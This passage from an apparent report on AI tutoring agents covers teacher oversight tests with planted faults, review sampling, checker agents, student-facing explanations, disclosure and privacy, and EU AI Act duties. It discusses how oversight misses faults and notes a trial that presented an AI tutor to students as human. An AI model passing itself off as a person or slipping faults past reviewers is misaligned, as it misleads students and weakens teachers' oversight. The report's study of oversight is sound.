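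Asking teachers to rate the agent's replies can't replace this test. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers rated feedback without knowing who had written it, and they rated AI feedback more favourably when they thought it came from a person. However, when they revised their work, only the feedback's quality was significantly associated with how much of it they used.

Suppose eight faults of each kind produce these invented results:

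| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Faults found | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Median time to find one | 6 minutes |
| Sound turns wrongly flagged | 18 of 360 (5%) |
| Faults corrected | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Corrections that reached the student before the next exercise | 14 of 40 (35%) |

A school that reported only the 60% would leave out the 26 students who started the next exercise with bad advice. The 60% is also imprecise, since 24 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 45% to 74%. Results for a single kind of fault are even less precise. If teachers find none of the eight misquotations, the school clearly has a problem, but the difference between finding five and finding six means very little.

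### How many turns to read

Planted faults measure how well teachers detect mistakes. To estimate how often the agent makes them, someone has to read a random sample of real turns. If a share p of turns is faulty, the chance that n random turns include at least one fault is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the tutor's turns contain a fault, a random sample of 50 turns has a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one faulty turn. The reader needs 299 turns for a 95% chance.

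| Fault rate | Chance that 50 turns include a fault | Turns needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 97% | 42 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 5 in 3,617 (0.14%) | 7% | About 2,170 |

The 7% comes from *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which found errors in 167 of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a mock statistics exam, even though the model had the correct answers. The lowest rate, from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, may be too low because the count may not include the drafts that tutors approved. At 20 seconds per turn, 299 turns take about 100 minutes and 2,170 take about 12 hours.

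These figures assume that the reader recognises every fault. If the reader catches only 44% of faults, as in *EduPanel*, and the fault rate is 1%, reading 50 turns gives a 20% chance of finding a fault, and a 95% chance requires reading about 680. Even a perfect reader who finds no faults in 50 turns can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 6%.

The formula also assumes that faults occur independently, but they often cluster. In the statistics exam, 13 of the 38 tasks produced no errors. A sample from one lesson on brackets is therefore weak evidence of how the agent handles fractions, so the reader should draw turns from many topics and classes.

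#### Reading the riskiest turns

Teachers can find more faults in the same time by reading turns that are more likely to contain one. Suppose 10,000 turns contain 100 faults, and a rule selects the 1,000 turns in which an algebra checker rejected the student's line. If those 1,000 turns contain 60 of the faults, a rate of 6%, a random sample of 50 of them has about a 95% chance of including a fault, compared with 39.5% for a random sample of 50 from all 10,000.

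But a teacher who reads only the selected turns won't see the other 40 faults. One of these could be the agent's rejection of x + 2 = 7, because the algebra checker would accept that line and the rule would not select the turn. Only 0.44% of the remaining 9,000 turns contain faults, so a teacher would have to read about 670 randomly chosen turns for a 95% chance of including one. It makes sense to spend most of the reading time on risky turns and some on a random sample of the rest, and to calculate the fault rate separately for each group.

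### Automatic checkers as first readers

A program can read every turn, which no teacher can, and it sometimes catches mistakes that people miss. One video in *EduPanel* placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct in their first scores, but the AI judge flagged the mistake.

*When Verification Hurts* (Yasir, Tithi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a checking agent improves feedback on logic proofs. At each step of these proofs, a student applies a named rule to derive a new statement. For example, a student can use modus tollens to derive "not S" from "if S then D" and "not D". The researchers took 516 unfinished proofs from a university course, had a language model play the student, and compared three agents.

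| Agent | What it saw besides the student's attempt | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | The correct next step | Wrote feedback |
| Teacher | The correct next step, its rule and the statements it follows from | Wrote feedback |
| Judge | Everything the teacher agent saw, and the tutor's feedback | Improved or replaced the tutor's feedback |

Seven models each played every role, including the student. The table gives the share of best next steps for four of them.

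| Model | Before feedback | After tutor | After teacher | After judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 43% | 61% | 75% |
| Mistral Large | 24% | 38% | 42% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 77% | 84% | 80% |

The judge helped most when the tutor was unreliable. Part of the judge's advantage over the tutor came from seeing the full solution. But the teacher agent had the same solution, and with GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large the judge still scored 14 to 15 points higher than the teacher agent.

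Yasir and colleagues report that checking reduces performance by 4 to 6 points when feedback is already reliable, but that loss is relative to the teacher agent. Compared with the tutor whose feedback it checked, the judge lowered performance by one point with Gemini and raised it by three with DeepSeek. The results therefore support giving a strong tutor the full solution more than they support worrying that a judge will do much harm.

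The judge also had weaknesses that don't appear in these percentages. Experts who read a small sample found that when the judge replaced good feedback from the stronger models, its version was often too abstract to act on. Placing the judge after the teacher agent, which tended to reveal too much, helped only DeepSeek. No arrangement worked reliably on the most complex steps.

In one example, the student reached the correct statement "not S" by applying a rule called simplification to "if S then D", which is invalid. The tutor had "not S" as the correct next step and praised the reasoning. The judge caught the mistake but suggested turning "if S then D" into a form suitable for simplification, which cannot work because "not S" does not follow from "if S then D" alone. The student also needed "not D", which was already in the proof. A developer should therefore measure separately whether a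 checker finds a mistake and whether the correction it suggests is right.

The models in this study are old, and human students may respond differently to the feedback. Developers can get more relevant figures by running their own checker on the 40 planted faults and the 360 sound turns. Convincing comments don't show that a checker works, since the language-model juries described earlier often approved incorrect analyses.

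Suppose a checker catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of turns without faults. Among 10,000 turns with 100 faults, it would flag 565 turns, 70 of them faulty. A teacher who read all 565 and recognised 44% of the faults would find about 31, compared with two or three if the teacher read 565 random turns. The checker helps the teacher find far more faults in the same number of turns, but 69 would still get through, including 30 that the teacher never sees because the checker missed them.

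### When oversight fails the test

No study establishes a pass mark, so the school should choose one before it sees the results. For ordinary hints, the school could reasonably decide that oversight fails if any of the following happens.

- Corrections reach fewer than half of the affected students before the next lesson.
- Teachers miss every example of one kind of fault.
- Teachers spoil more sound replies than they repair faulty ones.

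Feedback that affects grades needs a stricter standard. After the test, the school should show teachers the faults they missed, because the right change depends on why they missed them.

| Result | Change to make |
|---|---|
| Teachers recognise the fault as soon as someone points it out | Give them fewer turns to review, chosen by risk |
| Teachers cannot see the fault even then | Show the exercise, the student's line and the reply together |
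| Teachers notice the fault but leave it | Make correcting as quick as approving |
| The correction arrives too late | Let teachers pause that kind of help, and show students the correction when they next log in |
| Teachers find fewer faults when they see explanations | Hide the explanation until the teacher has made a judgement |
| Teachers always miss one kind of fault | Add an automatic check for it |

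Teachers also need a real choice of actions. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations, and an AI system limited their choice to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People with one option made better decisions, because the system never removed the correct action when there was one, but they felt less responsible when the drone crashed. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. A tutoring screen with only an "approve" button could similarly weaken a teacher's sense of responsibility, and the teacher would have no way to correct a bad draft.

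After making a change, the school should repeat the test with new faults, since teachers will remember the old ones. If teachers still miss the same kind of fault, the school should stop counting on them to catch it. The agent should then not handle the affected task until an automatic check can catch the fault reliably or another safeguard is in place. In the meantime, students can use pre-written hints.

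## Deciding what students should see

Students read every reply the agent sends, while a teacher reads only a few. A student who knows why the agent sent a hint can correct a fault that no teacher has noticed. For example, if the agent says it sent the hint because of a bracket error, a student who miscopied the exercise can tell it so. Gabelmann and colleagues expect this kind of transparency to help people contest the agent's choices as well as trust them.

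Students also have an interest in knowing why the agent acts as it does. A student who asks for the value of x and gets a question back may think the agent is broken. One who keeps getting easy exercises may want to know which skills the system has rated as weak.

However, a longer reply is harder to take in. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A student who is learning to expand 3(x + 2) has to keep track of the 3, both terms and the rule that connects them. A practised student sees the whole step as a single familiar item. Extra text takes up the same limited capacity, so an explanation most burdens the beginners who need the hint most. Gabelmann and colleagues therefore keep MALA's replies short and hide the longer reasoning that helps the model produce them.

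The agent's hidden reasoning may also contain the solution. A student who learns which rule unlocks more help can satisfy it without doing the work.

### Four replies to one request

The student has written 3x + 2 = 21 and asked for x. The agent could reply in any of these ways.

| Version | What the student sees | What it gives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint only | "Look at the bracket again. What does the 3 multiply?" | The shortest route back to the algebra | The refusal is unexplained |
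| Hint with a one-line reason | The hint, then "You'll have to do this step alone in the test, so here's a hint instead of the answer." | An explanation that every student sees | 18 more words, which become tiresome if they appear each time |
| Reason on request | The hint and a button labelled "Why a hint?" | An explanation for students who want one | Many students will never press the button |
| Full reasoning | The answer key, the diagnosis, the estimate of 0.215, the course rule and then the hint | The most material to question | It gives away x = 5 and buries the hint |

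Even a one-line reason can reveal too much. "I'm giving you a hint because you multiplied the x by 3 but not the 2" identifies the error that the hint is meant to help the student find. The reason should explain the kind of help and leave the student to find the error. The software can build the reason from the course rule and the teaching action in the log, as with explanations for teachers.

Another problem with showing students the agent's full reasoning is that it may not describe what produced the hint. If a student wants to see more, the agent can show the worked solution and the recorded diagnosis after the exercise, when this can no longer spoil it.

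### Experiments on explaining a tutor's decisions

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the University of British Columbia and predates tutors built on language models. Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, used a program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, such as sudoku, in which several variables must obey a set of rules. The program compares a student's behaviour with that of earlier students and, if it predicts that the student will learn little, suggests a change, such as resetting the problem less often. Thirty students could press a button to see up to six pages explaining why and how the program had chosen a hint, and 17 received the same hints without the button.

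The 24 students who opened the explanations trusted the hints more than the 17 without explanations, found the hints more helpful and were keener to have them again. But they didn't learn significantly more. On average, they closed 49% of the gap between their first test score and full marks, compared with 45% in the other group. The students who opened the explanations spent an average of 38.5 seconds per hint on them, ranging from under a second to 140 seconds.

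The gain in trust is less certain than it looks, because the comparison leaves out the six students who had the button and never used it. Three of them said they hadn't wanted or valued the hints. Excluding them probably raised the group's average opinion of the hints, while similar students were still counted in the other group.

The effects also varied between students, which the averages don't show. Students who scored low on conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations, and those who scored high tended to learn less. Weaker readers found the hints more confusing with explanations, while stronger readers found them less confusing. Conati and colleagues tested several traits, so the result for conscientiousness could be a coincidence.

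#### Showing the reason without waiting for a request

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, followed up that result with the same program. They recruited students who scored low on both conscientiousness and need for cognition, the inclination to take on demanding mental work. The first page of the explanation opened beside each hint for 20 of these students, while another 16 had to press the button to see it.

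Only seven of the 16 students pressed the button for an explanation. Of the nine who didn't, four saw no need for an explanation, three hadn't noticed the button and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. Students who saw the first page automatically spent 34.1 seconds per hint on explanations, compared with 6.6 seconds in the other group. They also closed 70% of the gap to full marks, compared with 20% in the other group.

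That difference is 2.88 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an average effect of about 0.3 for human tutoring programmes. A short test on one algorithm, taken straight after practice, will usually show larger effects than a school mathematics test, but not normally this much larger. The groups were also small, and the two students in the button group who spent longest on the later pages learned very little. The study is good evidence that students read more when the reason is already on the screen, but its evidence that reading it teaches them more is weaker.

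The extra attention didn't last. Students looked at the first page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds the first three times it appeared, and for 5 seconds or less from the fourth. Automatic explanations seemed more distracting and confusing, though the differences weren't statistically significant. A warning box for students who closed the page early achieved little, as seven of the ten who saw it dismissed it.

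#### One sentence may be enough

A six-page explanation is long for a hint. *XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent* (Hostetter, Conati and colleagues, 2023) tested much shorter ones in a probability tutor. Before most problems, students chose whether to solve the problem alone, solve it with the tutor or study a worked example. The tutor sometimes suggested a different choice. Students who received suggestions with a personalised reason learned significantly more than those who received suggestions alone, and more than those who received none.

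The tutor originally gave single-sentence reasons, such as one recommending a worked example "to learn how some new rules work". The researchers built on these by designing new reasons to explain why the suggestion was better than what the student had chosen. They left out probabilities because, in earlier research, people didn't find them satisfying as explanations. A tutoring agent can likewise explain why it sent a hint instead of the answer, without mentioning an estimate such as 0.215.

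Sanz Ausin and Chi also found that students learned more from a tutor that chose activities by machine learning and gave simple explanations than from one that followed expert-written rules. An earlier version of the machine-learned tutor, without explanations, had shown no significant advantage over such rules. This suggests that the explanations helped, but the two comparisons used different students in different semesters.

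These tutors chose their help by rules or trained policies, and their designers wrote the explanations to match. An explanation that a language model writes about its own choice could sound just as good and be false, so the results apply best to agents that record the decision separately from the explanation.

*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) adds evidence about help on request. It covers 885 college students who were training as tutors and could ask for AI feedback during short lessons. The benefit depended on asking for the feedback. Keen students are more likely to ask, so the researchers also compared those who received feedback with similar students who would probably have asked if they could. This adjustment helps, but it can't account for every difference in motivation.

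### Showing students what the system thinks they know

An open learner model shows students the system's running estimate of their knowledge, often as a bar or a level for each skill. According to *Expert Cognition Dashboard* (2026), it is meant to support reflection, self-assessment and a sense of control. Some versions let students dispute or change an estimate.

Language-model tutors have begun to include open learner models. *IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) describes a programming tutor that shows students their new mastery estimate and the time until their next review as soon as they submit a corrected solution. Its six agents share one record of the student, which keeps earlier versions. This would make disputes easier to settle, because someone could look up when an estimate changed. *Expert Cognition Dashboard* also describes OLiMent, which connects an open learner model to a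 conversational agent that helps students understand and assess their learning goals.

Conati and colleagues review encouraging but limited evidence from older systems. Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven found positive effects in an algebra tutor designed to improve students' self-assessment. In a preliminary study of a job-interview coach, an open learner model seemed to improve users' interview skills and their view of themselves. The evidence on trust is anecdotal.

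The effect on motivation is harder to predict. A student who sees an estimate fall from 0.40 to 0.215 after one line of algebra might practise more, or might decide they are bad at mathematics.

#### How often a fair estimate is wrong

Even a well-calibrated estimate will be wrong about some students. Suppose 52 students have each written one wrong line, and the system estimates a 0.215 probability that each can expand a bracket. If the estimate is accurate, about 11 of them can, including about four who already knew the skill and slipped and about seven who learned it from the attempt. The message "You can't expand brackets yet" would be false for roughly one in five of the 52, while "Your last line had a mistake in the bracket. Try another one?" would be true for all of them.

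What students should see also depends on how the estimate of their knowledge was produced. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) argues that language models alone do not build lasting or reliable models of what a student knows, even after extra training. A teacher can at least show a student the arithmetic behind an estimate from Bayesian knowledge tracing, but nobody can properly explain a number that a language model produced without such a calculation.

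#### Letting students disagree

A student may have good reason to dispute an estimate, such as a copying mistake or work done on paper. But students who can raise the estimate themselves can also skip the practice. Conati and colleagues mention one anecdotal finding that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its assessment. Perhaps an estimate seems less like a measurement when students can edit it.

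One compromise is to answer each dispute with a new question. If a student says "I know how to do brackets", the agent could ask them to expand 4(x + 3). As in the earlier calculation, two correct answers would raise the estimate from 0.215 to 0.90. The student can quickly prove the system wrong, and the estimate still depends on their work. If the student disputes what happened, for example by saying they miscopied the exercise, the agent should also record the objection for the teacher.

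### Rules that students can see

Cohn and colleagues note from earlier research that students often put finishing a task ahead of understanding it. In Kadir's tests of ES-LLMs, some simulated students repeatedly typed "idk" ("I don't know") to get more help. If real students can see a rule such as "You can have a full hint after two attempts", they will know how many times to type "idk" to get the hint.

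Keeping the number secret provides little protection, because a class can work it out in an afternoon and share it. Rules that are hard to satisfy without learning something are safer.

| Visible rule | How a student could game it | A stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Make one attempt before a hint | Type a random number | Write a line that starts from the exercise |
| Get the answer after three hints | Ask for three hints without reading them | After two hints, see the method on a different equation |
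| Get help after a mistake | Enter a wrong answer on purpose | Get help with the first wrong line, not just the final answer |

The first stronger rule needs an exception for students who don't know how to begin. They should be able to choose "I don't know how to start" and get a question about the bracket.

The last row of the table is a practical concern for Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that the redesigned tutor offers little help before a student tries a problem and appears automatically after a mistake. Khan Academy also plans to give students credit for redoing a problem with the tutor's help. A student could exploit this by making a deliberate mistake, but would then have to work through the problem with the tutor, which is roughly what the designers want.

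### When students don't use the tutor

An explanation can only help students who use the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. They randomly assigned grades within each school either to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo or to continue their usual remedial mathematics. Students could open Khanmigo with one click. It gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers.

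Detailed records from the second year cover 563 students. Of these, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student used it on only 33% of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The researchers also sorted the messages by type.

| Type of message | Share | Example, as paraphrased by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to the tutor's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
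| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Little effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "whats the answer" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The short answers could show minimal effort, or they could be short because questions like "What does the 3 multiply?" need only a short reply.

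The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to what Khan Academy practice achieves without an AI tutor. Students received Khanmigo and the practice together, so the tutor may still have contributed some of the gain.

In January 2026, Khan Academy set the chat to open by default. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Students in a study by Bahel and colleagues did read more when an explanation opened automatically, but reading a page takes less effort than writing to a tutor, and those students were paid to spend up to two and a half hours in the study. So a school should not assume that an open chat window will lead to conversations.

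#### Answers are available elsewhere

Barshay reports that many students tried to get answers from Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. Chalkbeat's *Sal Khan once said AI would revolutionize schools* quotes a geometry teacher whose students were frustrated because Khanmigo made mistakes and would not give answers. These accounts are plausible, but the Tennessee trial didn't include a version that gave answers, so it can't show how many students stopped using Khanmigo because it withheld them.

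Students who leave the tutor can easily switch to a general chatbot, which will solve 3(x + 2) = 21 in seconds. In a survey from early 2025 that Gabelmann and colleagues cite, 64% of students regularly used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT.

There is still a good case for withholding answers. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutor-style guidance avoided that harm. So it is honest to give students the one-line reason about the test. The Tennessee trial did not vary how Khanmigo explained its refusals, so it is unknown whether that reason would persuade students to stay.

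Usability problems can keep students away before they see a hint. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes school trials of Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science in the UK, in which logging in and using mobile devices caused the clearest practical difficulties. Only six teachers answered the survey, but a failed login is easy to diagnose and fix. LA School Report reported that students using another AI tutoring programme averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the expected two 30-minute sessions.

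Giving students an AI tutor can also backfire. Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026) contrasts a study in which an AI tutor engaged middle schoolers with one in which an AI assistant made college students less engaged and hurt their grades. A school should judge what students see by how well they later work without the agent, and treat the number of messages as a sign of whether the agent had a chance to help.

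### Waiting for a person to approve the reply

Human approval makes a patient tutor even slower. Suppose 30 students each work for two minutes between messages, and one teacher takes 11 seconds to approve each draft, the pace estimated from the LearnLM workload test. Approving all 30 drafts takes 330 seconds, so each student works for two minutes and then waits three and a half minutes for a hint. One teacher could keep up with at most about 12 students.

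A student might open another chatbot while waiting for a teacher to approve a reply. To make this less likely, the agent can send routine hints immediately and hold only the messages that need approval. It can also display "A teacher is checking this reply" and suggest something useful to do, such as marking each term that the 3 multiplies. The software should show this notice only when someone is available to check the reply, because showing it after the teacher has gone home would be worse than showing nothing.

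### Telling students that a person is involved

According to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform in the LearnLM trial presented the tutor to students as human even when LearnLM had drafted the messages. This prevented students' opinions of AI from influencing the comparison between supervised drafts and human tutors. Schools have no such reason to present the tutor as human in everyday use.

The main argument for disclosure is that students need to know who is reading the chat to decide what to write. A student who thinks nobody will read it may not bother to report a mistake. Students also need to know who wrote a reply to judge it sensibly. A student who believes a teacher wrote "Now subtract 2 from both sides" may trust it over their own correct algebra.

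Disclosure can have drawbacks. Students may write less candidly, and a "checked by a teacher" notice can make a bad hint more convincing if the teacher approved it in a hurry. Students may also value the same feedback less once they know that an AI wrote it, as the trainee teachers in *AI, Expert or Peer?* did. These are reasons to word the notice carefully, but they don't justify letting students believe that an AI is a person.

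The wording should match what happens to the message.

- If a teacher approves every draft: "An AI writes these replies, and a teacher checks each one before you see it."
- If a teacher can look in: "An AI writes these replies. Your teacher can read this chat."
- If a teacher changes a reply: "Your teacher edited this message."

### Choosing by age, task and stakes

The evidence supports some parts of a display policy, and others depend on judgement. The table's third column lists findings, and the fourth lists choices that go beyond them.

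| Situation | What the student sees | Evidence | Design judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young children or weak readers | One short hint, with any reason read aloud | Explanations made hints more confusing for weaker readers in Conati and colleagues' study | Children may react as those older students did, and speech may help |
| Routine practice | A one-line reason the first time a rule applies, then a visible "Why?" button | Short reasons improved learning in a probability tutor, and attention to repeated explanations fell | One appearance per rule is enough |
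| The agent refuses an answer | The reason and a next step | Unrestricted answers harmed later exam results in one experiment | An explained refusal will keep more students working |
| An estimate changes the student's exercises | The skill in words, the lines behind the estimate and a question to challenge it | Older open learner models showed some benefits for learning and self-assessment | Words will discourage students less than a falling number |
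| A grade or placement is at stake | The evidence, the criteria and the name of a person who can change the decision | The experiments on hints did not test this | The harm from an unexplained mistake justifies the extra reading |

Age is only a rough guide to which explanations a student can follow. A fluent 11-year-old may understand one better than an adult reading in a second language, so the software could let anyone choose a shorter or spoken version. What a student should see can also change within a lesson. A student who is solving an equation needs the hint about a bracket. The explanation of why the agent withheld the answer can wait until the student has solved the equation and can pay more attention to it.

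A school or vendor can test the choices in the last column by showing the one-line reason to a random half of students, then comparing how many in each group keep working after a refusal and how well each group later solves similar equations without help. If half of students normally keep working, the test needs about 390 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. One class is far too small, so schools would have to pool results or ask the vendor to run the test.

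## Protecting student privacy and meeting legal duties

When schools pool results, they also share records of their students' mistakes. The log for 3(x + 2) = 21 helps a developer see why the agent sent a hint about the bracket, but it also records that student s-4821 left out the 2, asked for the answer and was working at 10:14 a.m. A year of such entries would show which topics the student finds hard, how often they ask for help and whether they do their homework late at night.

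### Separating the agent's decisions from the student's behaviour

To explain a hint, a developer needs the student's line, 3x + 2 = 21, the agent's label for the request, the result of the algebra check and the help the agent chose, but not the student's name. A teacher helping the student needs the name and the mistake, but rarely the prompt version or the rejected draft. The school can therefore store the developer's and teacher's records separately, link them by turn number and give each person only the part they need.

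Records of the agent's decisions can never be fully separated from data about the student, because many of those decisions are about the student. The log entry "The student multiplied x by 3 but not the 2" both explains the hint and describes the student. Other data, such as whether the student looked away from the screen, describes only the student, and the agent can diagnose the bracket error without it. For each field in the log, the school can ask whether the agent's decisions would be harder to explain without it. If not, the field only serves to watch the student and needs its own justification.

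Students seem to make a similar distinction. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 students in grades 7 to 11 at three public schools in China about which data an AI tutor could use to decide when to help.

| Data | Students willing to share it |
|---|---|
| Problem-solving steps | 74.5% |
| Frequent types of mistake | 73.0% |
| Time stuck on a problem | 55.2% |
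| Whether the student is paying attention | 34.8% |
| None of these | 8.5% |

The students were asked only what data the software could use, so they might have agreed to share less if a teacher could read the same data.

### Whether students hold back

*ITAS* warns that routinely showing instructors raw transcripts under students' real names could change what students are willing to ask. If students avoid typing what confuses them because a teacher might read it, the agent also has less information to help them. *From Prototype to Classroom* (2026), which describes the same tutor, reports that the designers responded by letting instructors ask an analytics agent about patterns across the class, but the agent never returns an individual transcript. This protects students, but if one student receives a wrong explanation, the instructor can't open the conversation to check it. Neither paper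 measured whether students asked more candid questions as a result.

The measured evidence that observation can change what people write comes from settings other than tutoring. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a paper about people who share AI accounts, cites a study in which social media users changed how they posted after learning that researchers were observing their data. It also cites research on the software platform GitHub, where people take more care over their contributions because others can see them. But posts are meant for an audience, unlike questions to a tutor, so these studies can't show whether a watched student would just joke less, ask fewer questions or ask better ones.

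Students' comments about AI at school mostly express worry. Some students wanted to keep parts of their chats out of the MRDash summaries. Another felt both helped and monitored, and accepted this as long as the data was used only for education. But *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* did not follow students over time, so it could not detect whether they changed how they asked for help. The University of Chicago describes high-school students who sometimes felt watched by AI checkers even when they had done nothing wrong. Those tools look for cheating, so students may worry less about a tutor's log.

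Teacher access may plausibly make students less candid, but the evidence doesn't establish that it does or show how large the effect would be. A group of schools could test this by randomly assigning half their classes to a policy where teachers can open any chat, and the other half to one where teachers see only class patterns and safety alerts. Students would know which policy applied to them. The schools could then compare how often students asked basic questions or admitted they were lost, and how well they solved similar equations without help. The total number of messages would be a poor measure, because a drop in off-task chat would look the same as a drop in questions.

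### Securly: safety flags in 1,300 districts

Securly sells internet filtering and safety services to schools. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports on the company's analysis of nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI in more than 1,300 US school districts from December 1, 2025 to February 20, 2026. Roughly one in five involved cheating or other problematic behaviour. The system deflected requests that fell outside district policy, 95% of which were attempts to get AI to do schoolwork.

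Securly flagged about 2% of all interactions (some 24,000) as possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. One student had asked a language model to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Another had asked an AI tool about suicide after a series of worrying searches. In both cases, Securly "unmasked" the student, and district officials learned of the danger.

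The 2% figure counts flags, and Klein doesn't say how many were justified. Securly flagged only 0.4% of students' internet searches. Its chief executive, Tammy Wincup, said it was too early to explain the difference, but noted that the company had spent years refining its search system and had only just begun to analyse AI chats. Students may confide more in a chatbot than in a search engine, or the newer system may raise more false alarms.

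Even so, a trained member of staff could check every flag before anyone contacted a family. The average district had about 18 flags in 12 weeks, out of roughly 920 interactions, and nobody would need to read the other 900.

### Dayton: a chatbot that invites disclosure

NPR's *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* describes a chatbot called Jordan that students at an alternative school in Dayton, Ohio, talked to for a few weeks. Many of the students would otherwise have been suspended or expelled. The chatbot says it feels unmotivated, asks students for advice and grades their responses for engagement and authenticity. District leaders wanted to see whether it would help students open up about their emotions and their lives outside school, which could be useful to therapists and staff.

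School employees, an outside evaluator and staff at the vendor, SchoolAI, could all view the chat logs, and administrators said they had told students and families this. A student whom NPR calls K found the conversations with Jordan helpful, and said that they felt like texting somebody and that the two had "built a little relationship". A student who knows that adults may read a chat can still write as if it were private, so a notice at the start of term may not be enough.

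The evaluator was Mike Kentz, the educator who grades students' chats with AI. He saw enough positive evidence to continue testing, but did not think Jordan was ready for the whole district, partly because every attempt to measure success measured only people's perceptions. The district had paid SchoolAI $72,600 for Jordan and other tools, and renewed the contract for $78,650.

The school hopes to learn mainly what students reveal about themselves when they chat with Jordan. In mathematics tutoring, the school wants to know about the algebra, and any personal disclosure is incidental. Dayton's access rules would therefore be too broad for a homework tutor. For example, an outside evaluator can judge whether the hint about 3x + 2 = 21 was sound without knowing which student wrote that line.

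### The safety argument for access

A student may tell a chatbot something they have told no adult. If the school stores that message and nobody reads it, the school isn't using information it needs to help the student. A rule against ever opening a chat would have left the two students in the Securly case with only the software's reply. These are good reasons for someone at the school to be able to read a chat and find out who wrote it.

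But they are reasons for a trained person to see a flagged message quickly, along with the conversation around it. They don't justify letting every teacher browse every chat, which would expose far more students and probably reveal emergencies more slowly. Alerts also have drawbacks. A false alarm can lead to a frightening phone call to a family, and a student who knows which words trigger an alert may avoid them. Nobody has measured how often that happens with tutoring agents, so a school should say plainly what it does with alerts and make sure students can also talk to a person.

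### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists four educational uses:

- deciding who gets into a school, university or programme, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

An ordinary homework tutor is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude tutoring systems that give personalised feedback, software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises, and dashboards that show teachers their students' progress. The classification depends on the intended use, so two systems that record the same mistake with a bracket can be classified differently.

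| Use of the tutor | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| It gives a hint about the bracket | No |
| It shows the teacher that 12 of 30 students left out the 2 | No |
| It writes an end-of-unit report that the teacher uses when setting grades | Yes |
| It recommends which level of mathematics class the student should join | Yes |
| It watches for cheating during a supervised test | Yes |
| It checks finished homework for plagiarism | No |

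The exclusion of tutors is open to challenge. Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes even when the results only steer a student's learning, and this arguably includes a mastery estimate that decides whether a student moves on. The Commission's draft guidelines limit the category to assessments that count towards a final decision, such as a grade. This reading is sensible, because otherwise almost any adaptive exercise would be high-risk, but the guidelines would not bind a court even in their final form. A tutor that did fall within Annex III would also be hard to exempt as a system that performs only minor tasks, because Article 6, the European Union's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, rules out those exemptions for any system that profiles people.

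Schools can also make a tutor high-risk themselves. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of the provider, the company that put the system on the market. A 2026 amendment releases the original provider from its duty to help if the provider had clearly ruled out such a change. A school that starts counting a homework tutor's reports towards term grades could therefore take on the provider's legal duties without having access to the software.

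#### Logging, information and oversight

Five articles set the duties most relevant to the agent's records and the people who oversee it. They are binding only for high-risk systems, but they make a useful checklist for other AI tutors.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to record relevant events automatically | Log that the algebra check rejected 3x + 2 = 21 |
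| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that help the school interpret the output, including its accuracy and limits | Explain what an estimate of 0.215 means |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and stay alert to automation bias | Let a teacher restore the estimate to 0.40 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Store the result of the check |
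| 26 | School | Follow the instructions, assign competent and trained overseers with authority and support, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them | Give a named teacher the time and permission to change the estimate |

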